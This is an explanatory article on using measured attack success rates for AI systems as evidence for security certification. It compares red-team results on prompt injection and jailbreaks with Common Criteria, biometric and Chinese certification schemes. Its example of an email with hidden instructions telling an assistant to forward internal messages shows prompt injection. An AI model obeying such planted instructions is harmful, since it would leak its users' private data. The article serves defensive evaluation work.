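# Using measured attack success rates as evidence for security certification of AI systems

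## What an attack success rate and a security certificate tell you

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, under a stated test procedure, that achieve the attacker's goal. AI developers and outside testers publish these rates to show how well a system resists attempts to misuse or subvert it. A security certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated security requirements. Governments and companies have relied on such certificates for decades when buying smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Developers now give AI models access to email, source code and payments, so buyers and regulators have the same reasons to want certificates for products built on these models. The attack success rate is the most readily available measurement to use as evidence. Whether it is suitable depends on how it is measured and what a certificate commits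 its issuer to.

### Counting successful attacks

Most published attack success rates for language models concern jailbreaks or prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it act against its intended use, often by hiding them in content it reads. The AI company Anthropic publishes a long test report, called a system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden instructions too, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages.

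The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the usual formula for attack success rate as successful attacks divided by total attempts, times 100%. Five successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 0.5%. The measure comes from research on image classifiers and similar models, where success meant a wrong label, which anyone could check. Testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, requires more decisions. Before calculating a rate, the tester has to choose the attacks, the attacker's goals, the number of tries and the judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded).

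Anthropic's coding tests show how much attack success rates depend on the choice of attacks. The security firm Gray Swan trains an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against newer ones. Without extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the rates rose to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and 90.93% for Opus 5. Neither model had changed, but Opus 5 went from looking more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to looking clearly weaker. Rankings can also change between benchmarks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matched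 Anthropic's best models in tests with adaptive attacks (attacks designed or adjusted against the particular defence) but trailed two of them on a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

That benchmark family, called Indirect Prompt Injection, counts an attack as successful when the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment the user never wanted. A test with a broader goal, such as any departure from the user's instructions, would give a higher rate for the same model. The rate also depends on the setting. Within 15 tries, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. VentureBeat found a wider gap in the results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6: no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment,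 and 17.8% on a single attempt in a graphical one. An overall rate averages such settings in whatever mix the tester chose. It also counts every success equally, so it doesn't show how severe the successes were. In Anthropic's browser tests of Fable 5.1, 2.64% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off, and staff who reviewed the successes by hand found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

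When an attack's goal is an action, a program can often judge success by checking whether the file was sent or the payment went through. Jailbreaks are harder to judge because a person or another model has to decide whether the text gives real help. Judging errors distort the measured success rate most when successes are rare. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, or eleven times the true rate.

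The tester also has to say exactly what is under attack, because a product consists of a model and the safeguards around it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 with a feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without that feature, the rate was 3.7%. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, a filter for cyber misuse repeatedly diverted requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which served 95% of those that got a valid response. All the successful attacks went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% success rate reported for Fable 5.1 therefore largely measures Opus 4.8. It is still the right figure for a customer who buys the product with the filter in place, but not for a researcher who wants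 to know about the model itself.

### From one try to many

Attackers can usually try again. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an attack on a system succeeds in 0.1% of attempts (*p* = 0.001), the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 1% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000. An automated attacker may need very little time to make 1,000 attempts, so a success rate that looks negligible for one attempt may provide no assurance of security.

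The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects another. Real tests seldom meet either condition, and measured curves usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one of the longer published series, from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, with success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The table compares those figures, and the ones in Anthropic's September 2026 card, with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

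| Model | Reported by | One try | Number of tries | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The last row, for Fable 5.1, has too few successes to show whether the curve flattens. Anthropic reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07% at one try. From that rate, the formula gives 0.7% at ten tries and 1.0% at fifteen, which match the measured rates. The same flattening appears only when the formula starts from the published one-try rate, which is rounded to 0.1%. The gap for Opus 4.5 at a hundred tries is far too wide for rounding to explain.

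The flattening occurs mainly because some targets are easier to break than others. If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average rate is 0.1%, as in the worked example above. After 1,000 tries on each, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the share broken is about 10%. The formula gives 63% for ten scenarios with a 0.1% rate each. When targets differ in difficulty, the average success rate after repeated tries is always lower than the figure obtained by putting the average single-try rate into the formula.

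Anthropic's coding tests show this pattern. With a safeguard that inspects incoming data for injected instructions, the original Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at each should have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but they did so in only 18. A developer could truthfully report this test as a 2% or a 45% success rate, depending on whether it counted attempts or scenarios (Anthropic reports both). The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in graphical-interface tests levels off in the same way. With a first-try rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts more than 99% by the 24th try, but VentureBeat reports 78.6% after 200.

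The flat part of such a curve shows the limit of the attacker tested, and a stronger attacker may still do better. With the same safeguard running, the stronger Shade broke 36 of the same 40 scenarios, including most of those the first attacker had failed to break.

The independence assumption can also fail in more than one way. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try, so the curve can climb faster than the formula predicts. Two systems with the same attack success rate can also pose very different risks to someone who has to plan for the worst case. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes, and the measured rate is 0.1%. If any such email works on about one reading in a thousand, because models respond with some randomness, the sender can expect roughly one victim. If instead one email design in a thousand works every time,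 the mailing will probably catch nobody but has a small chance of catching everybody.

The number of tries an attacker is assumed to get is part of the threat model, which also states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can reach. Anthropic describes the threat model behind its Shade tests as deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers do not know the target deployment and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who must keep probing one company's assistant, but weaker for one who can buy access to the same model and practise in private.

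### Testing, certification, accreditation and conformity assessment

Once the testing choices are disclosed, an attack success rate lets buyers compare products that went through the same test. In early December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gave results from Gray Swan's public tracker, in which the probability of compromise across 15 prompt injection attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer can see which of the two is safer to connect to a mailbox. More testing won't settle whether 2.3% is good enough for a product that handles payments, because someone has to set a requirement first and someone has to vouch that the product meets it.

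*Testing* is the narrowest of the jobs that standards bodies distinguish. A laboratory, which may belong to the maker, determines some property of a product by a set procedure and reports the result. The laboratory is responsible for following the procedure properly. In *certification*, a body independent of both maker and buyer reviews the evidence against written requirements and attests that the product meets them. The certifier is responsible for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The certificate typically names the product, version, configuration and requirements, and often an expiry date, and it covers nothing outside those terms.

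The issuer may be a private company or a public authority. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, one organisation usually examines the product and another issues the certificate. In Germany, for example, a commercial laboratory does the examination and the Federal Office for Information Security issues the certificate. This separation gives the buyer some protection against a laboratory that wants to please the maker who pays it.

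*Accreditation* applies to the organisations that do the checking, although people often speak of "accredited products". An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial in a particular kind of work. *Conformity assessment* is the broadest term and covers any procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard. The maker may carry it out alone and sign a declaration, or the law may require a third party. For some products in the European Union, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates for the task.

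In these terms, a system card is a test report. Gray Swan, an outside firm, ran some of the tests in Anthropic's cards, and British and American government institutes helped create its benchmark, which makes the results more credible than those of purely internal tests would be. But no authorised body has attested, based on these results, that Fable 5.1 meets a security requirement. A management system certificate can also be mistaken for a certificate of a model's security. One issued under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers a company's processes but not its models' resistance to prompt injection.

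A certificate also has to last. Common Criteria certificates commonly run for five years, but AI products and the attacks on them change much faster. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Gray Swan results in which an attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts, the lowest of any model compared. On 1 September, Anthropic put the same model at 4.8% on the updated benchmark. The update added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and requests that tripped certain filters now went to an older model. The rerouting probably accounts for little of the rise, since Anthropic found with two other models that rerouted requests were no easier to attack on this benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Opus 5.5. A certificate for Opus 5 would not have covered the new model, although its *System Card*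 (Anthropic, 2026) reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test it includes.

If a certifier in July had set the limit at a 3% attack success rate within 15 attempts, Opus 5 would have passed. By September it would have exceeded that limit, with most of the certificate's five-year term left. The July test could still have been sound for the attacks Gray Swan had collected by then, but the buyer would be relying on the certificate against whatever attackers tried next.

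## Certifying against a stated level of attacker effort

A certifier can require that nobody with less than a given amount of time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment can break the product, which avoids tying the certificate to one collection of attacks. The best-established scheme that does this is the Common Criteria, which ISO publishes as ISO/IEC 15408, with a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, on how laboratories should evaluate products. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and the United States requires certification for products it buys for its national security systems. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory to review how such evaluations go wrong.

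The European Union runs its own version, EUCC, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*. EUCC has applied since February 2025. It uses the same standards and does not let makers assess their own products.

### From security target to certificate

An evaluation begins with a *security target*, in which the maker identifies the product and version, lists the security functions it claims and describes the threats they must withstand. The maker can write these claims itself or adopt a *protection profile*, a ready-made set of requirements for a product category such as passports or payment terminals. The maker also sets the boundary of the evaluation, and the laboratory evaluates what lies inside it and assumes that everything outside works as described. The maker of an AI assistant would have to decide whether the boundary includes the model, its filters and the tools it can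 use.

The maker then gives the laboratory the product, its manuals and, depending on the evaluation level, design documents and source code. Evaluators set the product up by following the manuals, since the certificate will apply only to that configuration. They test whether the security functions work as claimed, then try to break them.

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets the rules for this last stage, called vulnerability analysis. Evaluators first search public sources for weaknesses in the product. At all but the lowest level, they also search the design documents for places an attack might succeed, and at the two highest levels this search must follow a plan and cover all the design evidence. For each weakness that an attacker of the stated strength might exploit, they write a penetration test detailed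 enough for another evaluator to repeat. They can add tests as they learn how the product behaves.

The laboratory sends its verdicts and reasoning to the certification body in a confidential report. If the certification body has no objections, it issues the certificate and a public certification report. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes both documents for EUCC products, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires it to publish the security target too.

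### Scoring an attack

Evaluators need a cut-off, because an attacker with unlimited time and money could defeat almost any product. They therefore score each attack by the effort it takes and call this score its attack potential. The 2022 methodology, which is the current edition under EUCC, calculates the score by adding up points for five factors. Certification bodies may accept evaluations under the previous edition until the end of 2027.

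| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
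| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how products of that type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when the attack needs expertise in clearly different fields. Knowledge of the product is restricted if the maker shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

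The window of opportunity measures how much access the attack needs. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult beyond that. If the attacker can't get enough access to finish, evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can readily download. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive. Attackers can often trade one resource for another, such as better tools for time, so evaluators score the combination that requires the least effort overall.

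The total puts the attack in a band. The maker chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. If the attack works, its band determines which of those levels the product can still meet.

| Score | Attack potential | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
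| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to Basic attackers but differ in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities. AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance up to Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 up to Moderate and AVA_VAN.5 up to High. EUCC groups the first two levels as "substantial" assurance and the other three as "high".

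Suppose a proficient attacker finds a jailbreak in a week, using public knowledge, unlimited access to the model and an ordinary computer. The time scores 1, the expertise 3 and the other factors 0, for a total of 4, which is Basic. If the security target claims that the model refuses such requests, the product fails at every level. The rating would still be Basic if the developer limited access by banning suspicious accounts, because a week's access would rate as moderate, which adds 4 points and brings the total to 8.

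The top levels are very demanding for a product that anyone can use online. With public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment, only time and expertise can add points. To meet AVA_VAN.5, the product could have no working attack that takes an expert six months or less. A jailbreak that took an expert three months would score 16, which would limit the product to AVA_VAN.3.

These thresholds are conventions. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

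### Why one working attack is enough to fail

The vulnerability assessment fails if evaluators find a single attack within the chosen level that breaks a claimed security function. In the methodology's example, a product whose maker claims AVA_VAN.5 fails because an attack scoring 21 points succeeds, regardless of how many other attacks the product withstood. The reasoning is that real attackers will reuse an attack that works rather than pick at random from the evaluators' list. A tester can lower an attack success rate by adding a thousand weak attempts, but doing so would not change this verdict.

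The methodology's worked example shows how a very low success rate can still mean failure. Users log in with a four- to six-digit number with no repeated digits or runs such as 7654. In the worst case, a user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

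Each guess has a 0.02% chance of success, lower than the 0.07% that Anthropic measured for a single prompt injection attempt on Fable 5.1. The login still fails, because a layman can get through it in a couple of days. (The board scores the attack at 1 point and calls it below Basic. By its own tables the score should be 2, and the Basic band starts at 0, but the product fails on either reading.)

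The success rate of an individual attack therefore affects the assessment through the time an attacker needs to succeed. If a jailbreak works once in a thousand tries and the attacker can send one request a second, a thousand tries take about 17 minutes, and the low rate adds nothing to the score. If the provider allows only ten tries a day, the same jailbreak would take more than three months. The methodology lets evaluators extrapolate from a first test to the number of attempts an attacker would need, so they wouldn't have to make all thousand tries. It also lets them justify a different rating when an attack depends on an unlikely coincidence. A measured rate is useful evidence for both judgements, provided that it is for one attack and not an average over many.

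### What the buyer learns

The main argument for this method is that buyers can see from the certificate which attackers the product should resist. A shop worried about opportunists and a ministry that expects a foreign intelligence service can each compare the AVA_VAN level with the attackers they face. A 2.3% attack success rate is much harder for them to use, because it leaves out how much effort the successful attacks took. The scoring also helps whoever writes the requirements, who can list the attacks that the product must withstand, score each one and choose the level that covers the highest score.

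A pass means only that the evaluators found no attack within the limit. Patel points out that the methodology can prescribe a search but has no procedure for finding an unknown flaw. The depth of the search depends on the evaluators' skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Researchers defeated one certified PIN-entry device with little more than a paperclip. In 2017, researchers published ROCA, a flaw that exposed secret encryption keys in chips that had passed a higher level of evaluation, against attackers of High potential. These cases show that evaluators can miss both simple and sophisticated attacks, but Patel does not estimate how often they do.

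Buyers may also assume that a certificate covers stronger attackers than it does. Evaluations against American protection profiles generally cover only Basic attackers, and Patel argues that products submitted for certification tend to attract stronger ones. The level is public, but Patel doubts that many buyers check it.

Scoring also requires judgement. Evaluators might disagree about whether someone who has spent a year jailbreaking models is proficient or an expert. If the attack took a month, it scores 7 points for a proficient attacker and 10 for an expert. The product fails at every level with 7 points but qualifies for a "substantial" certificate with 10. Evaluators must also judge whether several minor weaknesses combine into an easier attack.

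The schemes address this objection with shared rating guides. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) describes how vendors, certification bodies and laboratories jointly maintain a procedure for rating attacks on hardware. EUCC requires such guides for smart cards and for secure hardware such as payment terminals. The guide for secure hardware, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), adapts the rating factors to physical devices and has its own scoring table and sections on particular kinds of attack. In December 2025 the Commission updated its list of required guides to the second version of both. EUCC also requires peer review, at least every five years, of certification bodies that issue "high" certificates. These measures should make ratings more consistent between laboratories, but they can't ensure that a laboratory finds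 the attack.

### Keeping a certificate current

Evaluations commonly take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. The result applies to one version of the product, so when the maker ships a security fix, customers have to choose between the certified version with a known flaw and the fixed version without a certificate. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* notes that makers may hesitate to strengthen a certified product because changes break the certification.

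EUCC has several ways to reduce this problem. If a change doesn't weaken the assurance behind the certificate, the certification body treats it as minor and adds a maintenance report. A major change requires a new evaluation, in which the laboratory reuses earlier results that still apply. Fixing an exploitable vulnerability normally counts as major, which could leave customers waiting for a repair. A maker can avoid the wait by having the laboratory assess its patching procedure during the original certification. The maker may then release a fix for a critical vulnerability immediately, as long as it sends the fix to the laboratory within five working days.

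A product can also lose its resistance without changing, because attacks get easier. The jailbreak that took an expert three months scored 16, but once somebody publishes it, a layman can copy it in an afternoon and the score drops to 0. According to the methodology, attackers need little expertise when others have built tools and distributed them freely.

EUCC therefore requires certificate holders to keep monitoring for new vulnerabilities, analyse the impact of each and, where applicable, calculate its attack potential. If a vulnerability falls within the certified level and the maker can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. A holder can also ask for a *re-assessment*, in which the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product against current attacks. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues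 one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

None of this guarantees regular retesting. Certificates can last five years, or longer with special approval, and a re-assessment usually starts when the holder asks for one or the certification body sees a reason. National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year, but at that minimum rate they would reach at most about a fifth of them in five years. This schedule may be adequate for smart cards, but Anthropic released a successor to Claude Opus 5 within months. Retraining's effects on a model's behaviour are hard to confine to one function, so a certification body would probably treat a new model as a major change.

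### Applying the Common Criteria to AI products

AI raises a more basic difficulty than speed, because Common Criteria requirements work best as lists. If a maker claims twelve encryption settings, for example, an evaluator tries each of them. A model's behaviour is a learned function, with no list of permitted inputs and outputs to test. Patel considers it an open problem what to require of a machine-learning component and how an evaluator would check it.

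Standards bodies have begun work on both the scoring and the requirements. The draft standard ISO/IEC 25959 would supply an attack potential table for AI. Its published scope, in ISO's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, covers image recognition for uses such as face recognition, driving and video surveillance. The editors want to cover more than image recognition. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a talk for the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, describes a team from China, Korea, Japan and the United States that is writing attack scenarios for deep learning, including language models and agents. Testing the resulting scores on a model product is only a possible later project. Until someone does that, evaluators have little basis for deciding whether a month spent attacking a chatbot should score the same 4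 points as a month spent attacking a firewall.

A second draft, ISO/IEC 26160, covers the rest of the evaluation. ISO plans notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps to AI, and is considering a new class of security requirements for AI functions. The project began in February 2026, according to DIN's *Enhancing the ISO/IEC 15408 series and ISO/IEC 18045*. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set up a working group with evaluation laboratories in 2025. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), the group has developed general methods based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions, and wants international approval for them.

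ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems. Evaluators using it would apply ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing to the system's AI-specific assets, as defined in a draft European standard, whereas other approaches concentrate on exploiting the model itself. Laboratories already have most of the skills for this. Whether such a certificate would help a maker meet EU law on AI is a separate legal question.

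Even with a suitable profile, an AI product would have trouble reaching the upper levels of EUCC. Laboratories can normally evaluate a product at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 only if it belongs to a listed technical domain or is covered by a listed protection profile. The lists include smart cards, secure hardware and devices for electronic signatures, but nothing specific to AI. Any other product needs an exception from the national authority, so in practice most AI products can go no higher than AVA_VAN.3.

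The lower levels could be just as hard to reach if the security target includes the model's resistance to manipulation. Even with a safeguard running, Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker broke most of the coding scenarios against Fable 5.1. Its score would depend on the time and expertise spent building it, which the published rates don't include. But a laboratory would need only one successful attack scoring 9 points or fewer to fail the product at every level. A maker could avoid this by leaving the model's behaviour outside the boundary and claiming only that, say, the login system and stored data are secure. The certificate would then be valid and easier to obtain, but it would tell a buyer nothing about the risk of prompt injection.

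## Schemes in which a measured success rate decides the result

Certification schemes for face and fingerprint recognition will pass a product that testers have fooled repeatedly, as long as the measured rate stays under a fixed limit, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation fails a product over one working attack. The biometric schemes test *presentation attacks*, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photo, a video or a moulded fingerprint. Older accuracy tests measured only how often a device accepted a random stranger or rejected its owner. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained, when Google's phone system adopted spoofing tests, that those rates provide little information about resistance to attack because nobody in the test is trying to deceive the sensor.

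### Counting attacks by type of fake

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defences against these fakes and reporting the results. In it, ISO/IEC (2024) defines several error rates, including:

- *Attack presentation classification error rate*: the share of attempts with one type of fake that the detector takes for a real face or finger. If the detector catches 141 of 150 paper masks, the rate is 9 in 150, or 6%.
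- *Bona fide presentation classification error rate*: the share of genuine attempts that the detector takes for fakes.
- *Impostor attack presentation accept rate*: the share of attempts with one type of fake in which the whole system, including the part that matches a face or finger to its owner, lets the attacker in.

The impostor accept rate is an attack success rate for a single type of fake, and certification schemes set their limits on it.

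An average over all the fakes could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 types of fake 150 times each, and one type succeeds 140 times while the other 13 always fail. The average success rate is 6.7%, yet anyone who knows which fake to use will get in almost every time. The standard therefore requires a separate figure for each type. It recommends summarizing a detector's resistance to attackers of a given attack potential by the highest rate among the fakes they could use. ISO/IEC reasons that attackers will use whichever fake is most likely to work, and that the true rate would be lower only if they chose at random or for convenience. It also warns that the results give no information about untested attacks.

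A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by rejecting nearly everyone. In one of ISO/IEC's illustrations, a strict setting stops every fake but rejects the owner 65% of the time. A looser setting rejects the owner only 1% of the time but accepts 41% of the fakes. Evaluators must report both kinds of error, and certification schemes limit both.

### Limits for phones and remote identity checks

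Schemes that use the standard set their own pass marks. The FIDO Alliance sets its pass marks in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The alliance, an industry association that promotes passwordless sign-in, certifies the biometric parts of sign-in devices. It also certifies software that compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

FIDO grades fakes by the time, expertise and equipment needed to make them, a simplified form of attack potential. Level A fakes, such as a printed photo, take a layman less than a day with standard equipment. Level B fakes, such as moulded fingerprints and paper masks, take someone proficient up to a week. The test leaves out Level C fakes, which take experts more than a week.

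For each product, the laboratory chooses six Level A and eight Level B types of fake, and tailors four of the Level B types to the product's technology. It recruits 15 people, makes one fake of each type for each person and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries per type and 2,100 in all. The product may accept each type at most 10 times in 150 to meet a 7% limit, or 22 times to meet a 15% limit.

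Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* places each face, iris or fingerprint system in one of three classes. Apps can use a Class 3 system, the strongest kind, to confirm who the user is, but not a Class 1 system. Testers enrol at least ten people and make at least ten attempts on each, for a total of at least 100 attempts per type of fake. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*, Android requires independent testing of the attack success rates.

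| Scheme | Limit for any one type of fake | Limits across types |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO BioLevel 1 and 1+ | 15% | None |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 and 2+ | 7% | None |
| FIDO remote face verification | 7% | 4% overall |
| Android Class 3 | 40% | 7% overall, 7% for Level A, 20% for Level B |
| Android Class 2 | 40% | 20% overall, 20% for Level A, 30% for Level B |
| Android Class 1 | 40% | 30% overall, 30% for Level A, 40% for Level B |

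Android's limits therefore allow some averaging. A Class 3 phone could accept one type of Level B fake in 40% of tries if it rejected the other types often enough to stay within the broader limits. Android strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that phones in this class accept each type in at most 7% of tries.

Both schemes prevent testers from lowering the measured success rate with hopeless attempts by counting a fake only if it can fool a comparable system that has no spoof detection. For faces, Android also has testers vary conditions such as the angle and lighting, then measure the rate in the position where each fake works best. An AI tester could similarly count only attacks that work on an unprotected model.

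The limits are policy choices. FIDO's draft rules of January 2018 would have allowed rates of almost 50% for a few types of fake. FIDO adopted the 7% limit in 2020 and added the 15% tier a year later. The measurements are also imprecise. Android recommends aiming for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so a phone measured at 7% could have a true rate from 2% to 12%. For accidental matches between strangers, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to fall below the limit, but for fakes it compares the raw count with the limit. It expects vendors to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck.

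### Why a rate works for biometrics

A 7% success rate would be far too high if attackers could keep trying. If each try were independent, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five tries and would almost certainly get in within a hundred. FIDO therefore requires remote face verification products to allow no more than five tries, although laboratories turn this limit off during testing. Android's two lower classes can require the phone's PIN, pattern or password after three failures.

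Even a 30% chance may be tolerable for a phone, because the attacker also needs the phone itself and a copy of the owner's face or fingerprint. For each new victim, the attacker must steal another phone and make another fake. The number of cheap ways to make a fake is also limited, so a laboratory can test a good selection of them. FIDO assumes that attackers can buy the same phone to practise on, but they still need a new fake for each victim and still face a limit on attempts.

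AI products share few of these conditions. The cap on attempts is most applicable to jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. A provider can suspend an account after repeated attempts, although the attacker may open another. In prompt injection, the attacker is often an outsider who can send the same email to a thousand assistants. Each assistant receives one attempt, so no account reaches its limit.

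The range of attacks is also much harder to cover for AI systems than for fingerprint readers. Anyone can easily reword a written attack or copy a successful one. Further training made Gray Swan's automated attacker far more successful on the same scenarios, whereas a fake fingerprint is unlikely to improve that much between the laboratory test and a theft.

Grading attacks by the effort they require would be easier to adopt, and it would at least stop a tester from averaging a copied jailbreak with one that took an expert three months to develop. But evaluators don't yet have a tested scoring table for language models.

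FIDO sets no maximum success rate for biometric *injection attacks* (which are different from prompt injection), where the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a recording or deepfake directly into the software. Instead, the vendor documents its protections and the laboratory checks the documentation, though FIDO may add penetration testing in future. This is probably a closer precedent for AI than the rate-based tests with masks and moulds, because most attacks on language models are also digital.

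A fixed rate could still be reasonable for a narrow AI product, such as a company's staff-only assistant that reads no outside content and locks an account after a few suspicious requests. An agent that reads email from anyone is much harder to certify this way.

### China's pass marks for generative AI

China applies numerical pass marks to generative AI services through *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion.

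The provider prepares three banks of questions, and assessors then test the model on random samples from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
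| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The bank of questions that the model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, gender, and health. A provider therefore can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic.

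The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. The requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so it tests the model rather than the whole product, and a provider can't reach 90% by filtering the answers afterwards.

Unlike ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard sets its pass mark on an average across all the risks. Seven of the 31 risks concern the rights of other people, including their privacy, reputation and likeness. The question bank needs only 20 questions on each, or 140 in total, which is 7% of a bank of 2,000. A model that answered all 140 unacceptably could therefore still score about 93%. The refusal test wouldn't necessarily catch this, because its questions have to cover only the 17 risks in the political and discrimination categories.

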